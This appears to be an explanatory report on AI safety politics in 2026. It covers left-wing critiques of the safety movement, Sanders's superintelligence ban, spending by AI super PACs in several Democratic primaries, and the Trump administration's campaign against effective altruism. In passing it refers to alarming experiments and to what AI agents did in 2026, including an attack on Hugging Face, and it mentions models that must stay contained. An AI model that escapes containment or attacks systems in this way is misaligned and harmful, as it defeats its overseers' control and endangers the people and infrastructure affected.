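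Kagan-Kans's explanation is that researchers who expect rapid progress have tended to leave universities for companies, partly because they need expensive computers. Those who remain are on average more skeptical, and people on the left listen to universities far more than to companies. He also says left-wing writers contradict themselves about jobs, warning that bosses will replace workers with AI while insisting that AI can't do the work.

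That isn't quite a contradiction, since a boss can fire people because of a sales pitch and end up with worse service. Kagan-Kans also relies on quotations from a few magazines, podcasts and social media posts, which can't show what most people on the left think. "Seriously" is ambiguous too, and the "shadow report" to the Senate, with its long reading list, does engage with the subject. His evidence supports a narrower claim, that some prominent writers are unwilling to consider that AI might become far more capable. That is still a serious weakness, because someone who is sure the technology is fake will focus on exposing it and won't prepare for its effects.

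Kagan-Kans exempted politicians, especially Sanders, from much of this criticism. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was running for Congress on AI regulation, told him that politicians were ahead because voters kept telling them their worries. Magazine writers may go a long time without meeting anyone who disagrees with them about language models.

On their podcast in May, Bender and Hanna treated Sanders as a good politician who had fallen for doomerism. Their complaint that the alarming experiments were fiction became much harder to make after July. They could also object that he had spent his limited time on the wrong subject, but his fear of extinction doesn't seem to have pushed other subjects out. In 2026 he proposed one bill on data centers and utility costs, another on AI companies' wealth and a third on superintelligence.

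The dispute resumed in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Phillips quotes a post by Richard Seymour, who called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips also quotes a post by Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher, who asked how AI would actually kill everyone and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory and make a virus.

Robinson's question about how every last human would die deserves an answer, and people who warn of extinction often don't give one. Sanders mostly doesn't need to. When he unveiled the bill, he talked about a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and about threats to democracy and the financial system. Any of these would be terrible even if it didn't kill everyone, so a law that prevented a disaster like Chernobyl would still be worth having.

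Phillips makes a similar argument in *Jacobin*. He concedes that Silicon Valley has exaggerated before, with cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But he points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf is real. He thinks suspicion of the companies' motives is no substitute for looking at the evidence. Many of the people giving warnings are academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is worried about banks' computer systems, for example. Phillips argues that a reader can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still conclude that it is far more dangerous than the skeptics admit.

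This is probably the easiest position for the left to accept. It fits what the agents did in 2026, doesn't require anyone to embrace longtermism, and is compatible with complaints about hype. But it helps safety advocates less than they might think, because someone worried about banks may be satisfied with better computer security and would have no particular reason to support a permanent ban.

### Shakir's complaint

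Sanders's adviser Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development", Hashim reports, and contrasted them with people who have "far more committed views" about a pause. Bender and Hanna make nearly the opposite criticism. They think the safety movement takes an imaginary danger too seriously, while Shakir thinks it isn't acting as if the danger were real. All three are suspicious of its ties to AI companies, but a safety group could satisfy Shakir by supporting a pause, and doing so would only confirm Bender's low opinion of it.

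Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar charge against effective altruists and adds that they are too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams argues that humanists should take the lead instead. The documented ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic give the charge some support, but it doesn't account for groups such as PauseAI.

The response to the Sanders bill partly supports Shakir's view. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which was founded to warn about powerful AI. He told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach" and didn't endorse the ban, the strongest bill against powerful AI. Coziness with the AI companies is one possible explanation, but Steinhauser may have thought, as Reason magazine did, that the definitions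 were too broad, or that a bill with no Republican support would fail. Some of the companies' own employees were bolder. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the ban and said that "an existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path.

### New allies, and their terms

Safety advocates have clearly gained support on the left. In 2024 the prominent Democrats who spoke up about SB 1047 mostly opposed it. Two years later the chair of the Progressive Caucus wanted to go much further than that bill, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives saw a superintelligence ban as a top priority for Congress and for the party's possible presidential candidates. Ro Khanna, one of the eight who had asked for the veto of SB 1047, called in September 2026 for an agreement with China on inspections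 and safety standards. That is a smaller demand than a ban and would bind Chinese companies as well as those in his Silicon Valley district, but he no longer called the risks hypothetical.

Some Democrats have not gone as far. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have the standards agency NIST publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

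It's less clear that ordinary Democrats have taken up extinction risk. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats drove much of the increase. In NBC's exit poll, which Gage quotes, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters in ten states also voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local data center measures. None of these results separates fear of extinction from other concerns about AI, and Tom's Hardware attributes much of the anger at data centers to higher utility bills and noise.

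That is why Hashim described safety as a "very junior partner" in the populist coalition. He quotes Leicht's argument that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and more voters, so they will win when the coalition has to choose. For example, a Democratic committee chairman in 2027 might have the votes for only one AI bill. Unions and environmental groups would want data centers to pay for their own power and companies to compensate workers they replace. Safety groups would want the strongest models tested and kept off the internet until they pass. If the chairman couldn't fit everything in, he would probably cut the safety provisions first, because they have the fewest voters behind them.

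But Hashim was writing in the spring, a week after the data center bill, and the coalition has since moved toward the safety advocates. The September bill is mainly about their concerns, and the traits it bans are much like the ones they test for. Casar wants to outlaw recursive self-improvement, previously an obscure idea from their literature. Much of the content comes from the safety advocates, though they don't control the message, which Casar and Sanders put in terms of oligarchs and billionaires.

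AI safety advocates may also need someone else to deliver their warning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement raised the alarm before it had a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. Its protesters made hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to promise a pause if everyone else did. A commenter under Hashim's article, who writes the newsletter One Thousand Means, suggested that Sanders does better because nobody suspects him of advertising for the technology industry. Many people hear a sales pitch when Sam Altman warns about AI, but when Sanders gives almost the same warning, his audience knows he would like to tax Altman's company.

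In return, the populist left wants safety groups to stop treating Anthropic as a friend. That would be hard for groups that get money or information from the company, but not for PauseAI. The populist left also wants support for laws on jobs, health benefits and schools. Safety groups can usually give that easily, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did when it signed the Leadership Conference's letter. These demands are likely to grow, because an earlier edition of Gage's guide describes populists as treating harms in these areas both as real concerns and as a way to recruit people for bigger demands about wealth and power.

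Backing the moratorium on data centers is a harder request. Even some populists think it is a mistake to tie it to AI regulation, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model. It would make sense for safety groups to ask for something in return, such as a promise that the moratorium will end only when companies can show that their strongest models stay contained.

Finally, the left wants safety advocates to pick a side, which many of them have tried hard to avoid. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would meet "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation. This pressure helps a movement that has often preferred quiet persuasion, but it could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, isn't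 worried, and argues that taking up a popular issue makes a politician look better rather than making the issue look worse. One example is Sanders's criticism of Flock surveillance cameras, which right-wing users praised even though they said they couldn't stand him. A few friendly posts are weak evidence for a general rule, though Casar's hope of finding Republican votes for a narrow bill depends on much the same idea.

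## Did AI safety money in the 2026 primaries alienate progressives?

In February 2026 Bernie Sanders campaigned in Durham, North Carolina, for Nida Allam, a county commissioner who was challenging Representative Valerie Foushee in the Democratic primary. About a week later, a super PAC that favors stricter AI regulation began buying ads for Foushee. It spent about $1.6 million, and Allam lost by about 1,200 votes.

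When progressives oppose a candidate whom safety advocates support, that is a cost by the first section's definition. But Allam's supporters had several reasons to be angry, most of them unrelated to the far future. Two later primaries, in New York and San Francisco, help separate those reasons.

### Who pays for the two networks

Most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional races came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They run a nonprofit, Public First Action, with three super PACs attached. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC can support either.

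Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* report many of the donations below, mostly from federal filings:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by July 2026 |
| From companies | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; $100,000 from an affiliate of the AI company Perplexity | $40 million from Anthropic, all to the nonprofit |
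| From individuals | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; AI company employees, up to $100,000 each |

Journalists and campaigners often call these OpenAI's and Anthropic's super PACs, but both labels are imprecise. The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action two gifts of $20 million in company money, but said that the group could not use either gift to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei's $1 million was his own money, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

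The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign ads, but the gift can still free up other donors' money for them. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can now spend all of the other donors' money on elections, which doubles its campaign spending.

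It's hard to say who those other donors are. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September. About three quarters of that, $15.4 million, came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that federal law does not require to name its donors. The individuals the PAC did name gave far less, and the largest gift among them was $100,000 from Jan Leike, an Anthropic employee.

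### North Carolina's 4th district

Foushee's own campaign had raised just over $550,000 by February 11, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent nearly three times that amount to support her. She also got $600,000 in support from Article One, a PAC with no known connection to AI. Fox News (2026) put outside support for Allam at nearly $2 million, from groups such as Leaders We Deserve, which backs young progressives. Nearly half came from American Priorities, a super PAC formed to counter pro-Israel spending. In total, outside groups reported spending more than $4.4 million on the race, according to Moore (2026).

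Without Jobs and Democracy PAC, outside groups would have spent about three times as much for Allam as for Foushee. The PAC's ads made outside spending roughly even. Foushee won 49.18% of the vote to Allam's 48.22%, according to INDY Week. Allam would have won if one in every 200 voters had switched from Foushee to her.

The race was so close that the ads may well have decided it. When Allam conceded, she said, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress." But Foushee did best among people who voted early or by mail, some of whom voted before the ads began. The $600,000 from Article One could also have tipped the result. An endorsement of Allam from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Zohran Mamdani might have done so too, but both declined to give one.

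Justice Democrats, a group that recruits and supports left-wing challengers, had backed Allam. Five days before the vote, it said in a fundraising email, *Don’t let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026), that AI money was helping Foushee because she co-chaired the House Democrats' AI commission and would not join constituents fighting a proposed data center in the town of Apex. Foushee said she didn't support the data center but that local leaders should decide. Allam had signed Sanders's pledge for a national moratorium.

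Allam also campaigned on the war in Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the weekend before the primary, and the U.S. military had reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude. In her last ad, Allam told voters that the company behind the ads for Foushee had "powered Trump's attacks on Iran", as quoted in The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). The ads for Foushee presented her as an opponent of Trump and his immigration agency, and mentioned neither the war nor AI.

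In *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, Dayen focused on the commission. Jobs and Democracy PAC had also spent $300,000 on ads for Josh Gottheimer, another of the commission's co-chairs. Dayen saw "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest", the same charge critics had made about Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic. His article is about money, and it comes closest to the critique of longtermism when he skeptically describes the safety movement as worried about "hypothetically apocalyptic outcomes".

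*The Nation* published the angriest response three weeks after the vote. Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, compared the AI super PACs to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby that has spent heavily against left-wing Democrats. He argued that the left should treat the two lobbies, and the cryptocurrency lobby, as the same. He objected to high electricity bills, AI's use in war, biased algorithms and deceptive ads, and wanted the government to eventually nationalize the industry. He never mentioned effective altruism or longtermism. Andrabi is Justice Democrats' communications director, so his article and the fundraising email express the same organization's opinion.

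He also treated the two networks as one, accusing all the AI companies of opposing candidates such as Allam and Junaid Ahmed, who lost a primary in Illinois. But Leading the Future spent more than $1.1 million supporting Ahmed's opponent, according to Common Dreams. Public First and its donors had no reason to want Ahmed to lose to a candidate their rivals preferred.

Foushee's record makes longtermism an unlikely explanation for the anger. In 2023 she dismissed existential risks as science fiction and signed a letter in which the House Science Committee questioned the quality of safety research. Allam's supporters were therefore trying to replace one of the House Democrats who most openly shared the AI-ethics community's doubts. If they had been voting on longtermism, they should have preferred Foushee, and Public First should have looked for another candidate to support.

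Foushee also spoke publicly about Anthropic while the PAC was helping her. In a February 26 statement, she responded to reports that the company was weakening some of its safety commitments under pressure from the Defense Department, calling the reports "deeply troubling" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance*, 2026).

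Progressives were also divided. Foushee belongs to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which endorsed her. In the caucus's *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, its chair, Greg Casar, called the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic a danger to Americans' safety and freedom. Casar evidently thought a company could deserve criticism for its power and still be right to refuse some of the government's demands.

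### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, was a much more natural choice for safety donors. He wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers who fail to file reports or lie in them face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him.

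Estimates of the money spent on Bores's behalf vary with whose spending they count. Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed recorded $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC by June. That is consistent with *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against him. Stan gives Public First's share as about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million, but that figure covers every super PAC that favors safety rules, including money that didn't come through Public First, such as $3.5 million from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor.

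In Bores's race, several progressive groups were on the same side as the safety donors. The Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC, spent $250,000 on two videos about the billionaires trying to defeat Bores. According to Wimbish in *The American Prospect*, the super PAC's funders included the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the feminist group UltraViolet Action and the Working Families Party, a left-wing party that often supports Democrats.

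The Working Families Party endorsed Allam in March. In June it helped pay for ads supporting Bores, who was getting at least eight times as much help from Jobs and Democracy PAC as Foushee had. Money from that PAC was evidently not enough to make the party reject a candidate it liked.

The groups in the alliance still disliked Anthropic's role. Adam Green, a board member of the alliance's lobbying arm and a co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, said Anthropic "has more money but doesn't have clean hands". He meant that an AI company was badly placed to tell voters that other AI companies were deceiving them. The alliance couldn't match Leading the Future's spending, so it tried to make that spending embarrassing, much as Democrats had used Elon Musk's donations against his preferred candidate for Wisconsin's supreme court.

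The backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on Bores may have helped him somewhat. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and lost by a few thousand votes. Calvin credited the backlash for the gain, though more than $13 million of favorable advertising must also have helped.

Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, so his win was hardly a defeat for AI regulation.

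In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. Safety donors had spent heavily against a candidate who agreed with them about the law, and he now grouped Anthropic, their best-known company, with its rival. Safety groups can still seek Lasher's vote in Congress, but they will probably do better without Anthropic's endorsement.

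### San Francisco

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in California's 11th district. One of his two main opponents was Saikat Chakrabarti, a co-founder of Justice Democrats and Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. On April 20, Chakrabarti wrote on social media that the AI lobby had entered the race to "bankroll" Wiener as a reward for weakening AI regulation. He didn't name the super PAC in the post or say how much it would spend.

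Chakrabarti's main evidence was SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047. According to New India Abroad, he complained that Wiener had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and left whistleblowers with less protection than workers have in other industries. This is nearly the reverse of the distraction argument, because a critic who thought catastrophic risk was a fantasy would have no reason to want bigger fines in a law about it.

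Chakrabarti had a fair point about the law's weakness, but his explanation leaves out Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 and whose signature Wiener needed again. Wiener may also have made concessions to the companies, but the veto gave him enough reason to write a milder bill without a super PAC persuading him.

Individual donors are easier to trace. Larsen gave $100,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that supported Wiener, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave $25,000. One of Wiener's AI bills had angered some of his supporters, including Tan, so Tan probably didn't donate to promote AI safety. Both men had also supported Wiener's efforts to speed up housing construction. These figures come from The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (May 2026).

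Wiener's clearest loss of support on the left came in early April, when SEIU California, one of the state's largest unions, withdrew its endorsement. According to the same article, the union's stated reason was his opposition to new taxes on the rich. One proposal was a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, mostly to pay for health care. The other would have raised San Francisco's taxes on companies whose chief executives earn more than 100 times what their median worker does. The union withdrew its endorsement before Chakrabarti's post about AI money.

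Larsen's money still affects how the left sees safety donors. He and his company, Ripple, put $12.5 million into campaigns against the billionaire tax, far more than he spent on Bores. A union organizer who looked up the people funding AI safety candidates would find one of her main opponents on the tax, and would have reason to distrust him even if she had never read anything about longtermism.

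But unions treated Larsen's candidates differently. The American Federation of Teachers helped fund the Guardrails Alliance, which supported Bores, while SEIU California abandoned Wiener. The comparison is rough because these are different unions in different states. Still, SEIU California objected to Wiener's approach to taxing billionaires, not his AI policy.

Wiener won nearly 41% of the vote in the June primary. Connie Chan, a city supervisor with strong union support, won about 30% and Chakrabarti 18%, according to KQED's *Saikat Chakrabarti Launches Campaign to Support Connie Chan’s Bid for Congress* (2026). Chakrabarti then turned his campaign into a PAC for Chan. He said they agreed on ending weapons shipments to Israel, that she was the only remaining candidate who wanted to tax the ultra-rich, and that she didn't take corporate money.

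Pelosi endorsed Chan, but Wiener won, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026) reports that Chan conceded the day after the November election, when Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% in the count so far. Even if the AI money and the lost endorsement hurt him, the legislator who wrote safety advocates' best-known state bill will be in Congress.

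### What progressives objected to

In these races, progressives publicly complained about corporate money, data centers, war and taxes. The complaint about corporate money overlaps with the AI-ethics critique, since critics have long said that the safety movement is too close to AI companies. But people can believe that without thinking longtermism is wrong or extinction is impossible.

Watchdog groups fit the same pattern. In September the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, criticized donors on both sides in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It counted more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, and argued that this money drowned out ordinary voters. But it also listed what some insiders see as a "non-remote possibility of the destruction of humankind" among the reasons AI policy matters. For the center, companies'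 ability to buy influence over the rules was more worrying because the danger was so large.

Other groups did distinguish between the networks. In April the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, and 13 other organizations asked several Democrats, including Gottheimer, to reject an endorsement from Leading the Future. Their letter, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), objected to the network's Trump-supporting donors and its wish to override state laws. The excerpts they released did not name Public First, though it had also bought ads for Gottheimer. Some of the signers were AI safety organizations, which had an obvious reason to leave Public First out, but children's and disability-rights groups signed too.

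The sharpest objections came mostly from one part of the left. Justice Democrats backed Allam, its communications director wrote the article in *The Nation*, and one of its founders attacked Wiener. The group exists to defeat Democrats it considers too close to corporations, so it would probably have opposed a super PAC backed by Anthropic regardless of the PAC's goals for AI policy. Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money didn't yet have the same bad reputation among progressives as AIPAC money.

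Public First's choice of candidates makes further fights with such groups likely. Its candidates won 10 of the 11 races it had entered by July, with Bores the only loss, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win. In a safe Democratic district, the only serious contest is the primary, and the challenger often comes from the left. A safety group that wants allies among sitting members will therefore keep spending against the candidates Sanders endorses.

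Supporting both parties causes a separate problem. Citation Needed calculated that about 28% of Public First's spending had gone to help Republicans by June. The group had run ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who faced a strong independent challenger, and for Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. This makes sense for a group that needs Republican votes to pass a law, but it looks like helping the other side to a progressive who thinks a Democratic majority is the only way to restrain either Trump or the AI companies.

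### Public First's defense

Carson defends the spending by arguing that the industry started it and that legislators need protection. Leading the Future announced its fund of around $100 million months before Public First existed. If nobody had responded, every legislator would have learned from Bores's example that writing an AI bill brings millions of dollars in attack ads. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," Carson said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

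This is a good defense of the money for Bores but a poor one of the money for Foushee, because her opponent, Allam, was no ally of Leading the Future. Allam wanted to stop the construction of new data centers, which would have hurt AI companies more than anything Foushee was proposing. Public First could reply that a moratorium isn't a safety rule and that its money rewarded an incumbent who would help write real ones. It could also say that it didn't attack Allam, as Citation Needed recorded no spending by the network against any Democrat. But praise for one candidate in a two-way race hurts the other, and voters couldn't tell from the ads that AI policy was the reason for them.

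Against the charge that it is a front for Anthropic, Public First can cite the legal restriction on the company's gifts and the money it raised from other donors. Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the more than $80 million that Public First raised before the company's second gift. The charge would be hard to sustain if the rest came from thousands of worried people, but if it came from a few Anthropic employees and investors, Allam was closer to right than the legal restriction suggests.

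Public First Action could settle this by publishing its donors, but it hasn't. Friendly critics have objected too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Public First accuses its rival of hiding its aims while "keeping its own operations opaque". A spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, replied that the group was amplifying the public's call for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". His reply explains why the group wants to spend the money, but doesn't tell voters in Durham where the $1.6 million came from.

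## How does hostility from the left differ from hostility on the right?

In September 2026 the Trump administration launched a public campaign against effective altruism. Several AI executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI development, and President Trump responded that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, blamed a "pretty dystopian" ideology for the push for AI safety. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, recounts that on September 16 an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump and a promise that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

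The right is divided over AI. Steve Bannon's populists want strict limits on it, while the hostility to safety advocates comes mainly from the administration, technology investors and conservative media. These critics argue that "doomers" want the government to control AI companies, and that the resulting rules would let China overtake the United States. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, an opinion piece for the Daily Caller News Foundation, Erwin compares effective altruists to hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons. But many effective altruists support keeping advanced chips from China, which undercuts the charge that they want China to win.

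David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, attacked the movement's donors in November 2025, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. His evidence, as the *Fortune* reporter Roytburg (2025) describes in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, was a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, including how freely people can criticize a technology their government favors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaire donors talk about.

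The administration also quarreled with Anthropic. In February 2026, while renegotiating a deal worth roughly $200 million, Defense Department officials insisted that the company make its model Claude available for "all lawful purposes", according to Fortune (2026). After Anthropic resisted, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his statement.

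### Four points of comparison

| | Critics on the left | The administration and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Safety advocates exaggerate what AI can do, which helps AI companies and distracts from people already harmed | Safety advocates exaggerate AI's dangers, which holds American companies back and helps China |
| Who makes it | Academics, magazine writers, campaigners and some Democratic legislators | The president, Defense Department officials, investors and conservative media |
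| Power | Votes, endorsements and reputation, with control of congressional committees from January | Federal contracts, law enforcement and the veto |
| What would answer it | Distance from AI companies and their money, and support for laws on present harms | Fewer rules, full military access to models, and disclosure of grants |

The two sides disagree about whom the warnings help. Bender and Hanna think talk of doom helps sell AI by making it look powerful, while Sacks thinks it frightens the public and leads to harmful rules. Both could be partly right, if the same warning impresses investors and alarms voters. But they can't both be right about whom a strict safety law would burden, and the companies' opposition to SB 1047 suggests that the administration has the better idea. That opposition doesn't show whether the law would be worth it.

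Moral objections from the left and the right sound more alike than they are. In September a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author, a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there, wrote that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" (quoted in Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). The last of these objections resembles Torres's, but many progressives would count concern for foreigners in the movement's favor.

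William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, explains the right's objection more fully in the magazine Compact. He begins with a parent who loves their own daughter more than a stranger, and complains that effective altruists treat this preference as a defect. He objects to impartiality itself, whereas critics on the left mostly think the movement neglects the people with the least power in its calculations. An effective altruist who answers Torres by pointing to bednets for African children would therefore give the memo's author another example of putting foreigners first.

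Party membership doesn't reliably show which critique someone holds. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit". There is no sign that Gebru or Torres influenced this donor, so losing the donor's support would not be evidence that their critique had hurt a safety group.

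The biggest practical difference is power. A hostile article by Torres can embarrass a safety group, and a letter from Zoe Lofgren can make it politically easier for a governor to veto a bill, but the Defense Department can cancel a contract. The administration may also be able to threaten nonprofits more directly. Senators protested reported plans by Treasury officials to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning organizations in a letter posted on September 2 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The reported targets they named, such as the Open Society Foundations, were not AI safety groups. But many safety groups are also tax-exempt nonprofits, and an official who believes they are part of a Democratic donor's network might treat them the same way.

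### One exposé, two villains

Critics on the left and right both drew on Politico's 2023 report on the Horizon fellows. The left-leaning finance blog Naked Capitalism summarized it under the headline *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) and presented the network as a way for Silicon Valley to get the policies it wanted. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, described a "left-wing billionaire-backed" operation and added that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. It also repeated AI researchers' complaint that existential risk distracts from more urgent problems, so conservative readers got the AI-ethics community's main argument along with the partisan one.

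Two years later the Washington Examiner repeated Tim Stretton's objection to the fellows and added a newer figure, the $11.8 million that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofits, gave Horizon in 2023. But it also reported that the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had recruited Horizon fellows. That would be surprising if the fellowship were a left-wing infiltration effort.

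Both sides attack Moskovitz, but for different reasons. Mizell (2026), in the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, focuses on his being a Democratic megadonor. Critics on the left object to any billionaire having so much influence over policy. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues in *The New Republic* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. If Moskovitz also gave to Republicans, Fox might lose interest, but *The New Republic* would see the donations as further evidence that rich people buy access.

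Conservative writers also use a method that resembles the TESCREAL critique. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student paper *The Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) investigated Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, two nonprofits that helped organize the AI employees' letter of July 2026. Wang found that one of Guidelight's leaders had opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, and that another had donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

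These links are real, and readers of the letter may reasonably want to know about them. But they don't establish Wang's claim that effective altruists planned the campaign. Wang also finds it telling that Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is enough to explain the timing, and Lieu had been writing bills about dangerous AI since 2023. As with TESCREAL, a diagram of who knows whom can't show whether people agree because someone organized them or because they looked at the same evidence.

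Trump's campaign does not seem to have won effective altruists much sympathy on the left. Casar defended Anthropic against the Pentagon in February, but Gyauch-Lewis published the attack in *The New Republic* four weeks after the "Americanism" post. Two weeks later, Torres (2026) warned in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* that effective altruism "is taking over the world". Progressives can oppose both sides of this fight. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, lists Sacks on its "AI Villains Tracker" of the people behind Trump's AI policy.

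### Remedies that backfire

The two sides' demands conflict most directly over military work. Hegseth thought Anthropic did too little for the military. Accepting his terms might have satisfied the Pentagon, but it would have given Casar and Foushee, who had criticized the pressure on the company, reason to criticize it for giving in. Many on the left already distrust partnerships between AI companies and the military, and a feature in The Nation (2026) warned that the Pentagon's new AI strategy would give private companies even more power. Refusing didn't protect Anthropic from criticism on the left either. Nida Allam, who thought it did too much for the military, criticized it in an ad about the war in Iran.

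Recruiting allies has similar problems. If a safety group endorsed Sanders's ban on superintelligence, it would answer Faiz Shakir's complaint that safety groups are too cozy with the companies, but it would also help Republicans who want to portray AI safety as a left-wing cause. They can already cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). If the group hired Republican lobbyists instead, progressives would ask why it was helping Trump's party, and some conservatives still wouldn't be satisfied. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, complained that the movement had hired Republicans only "to provide them cover".

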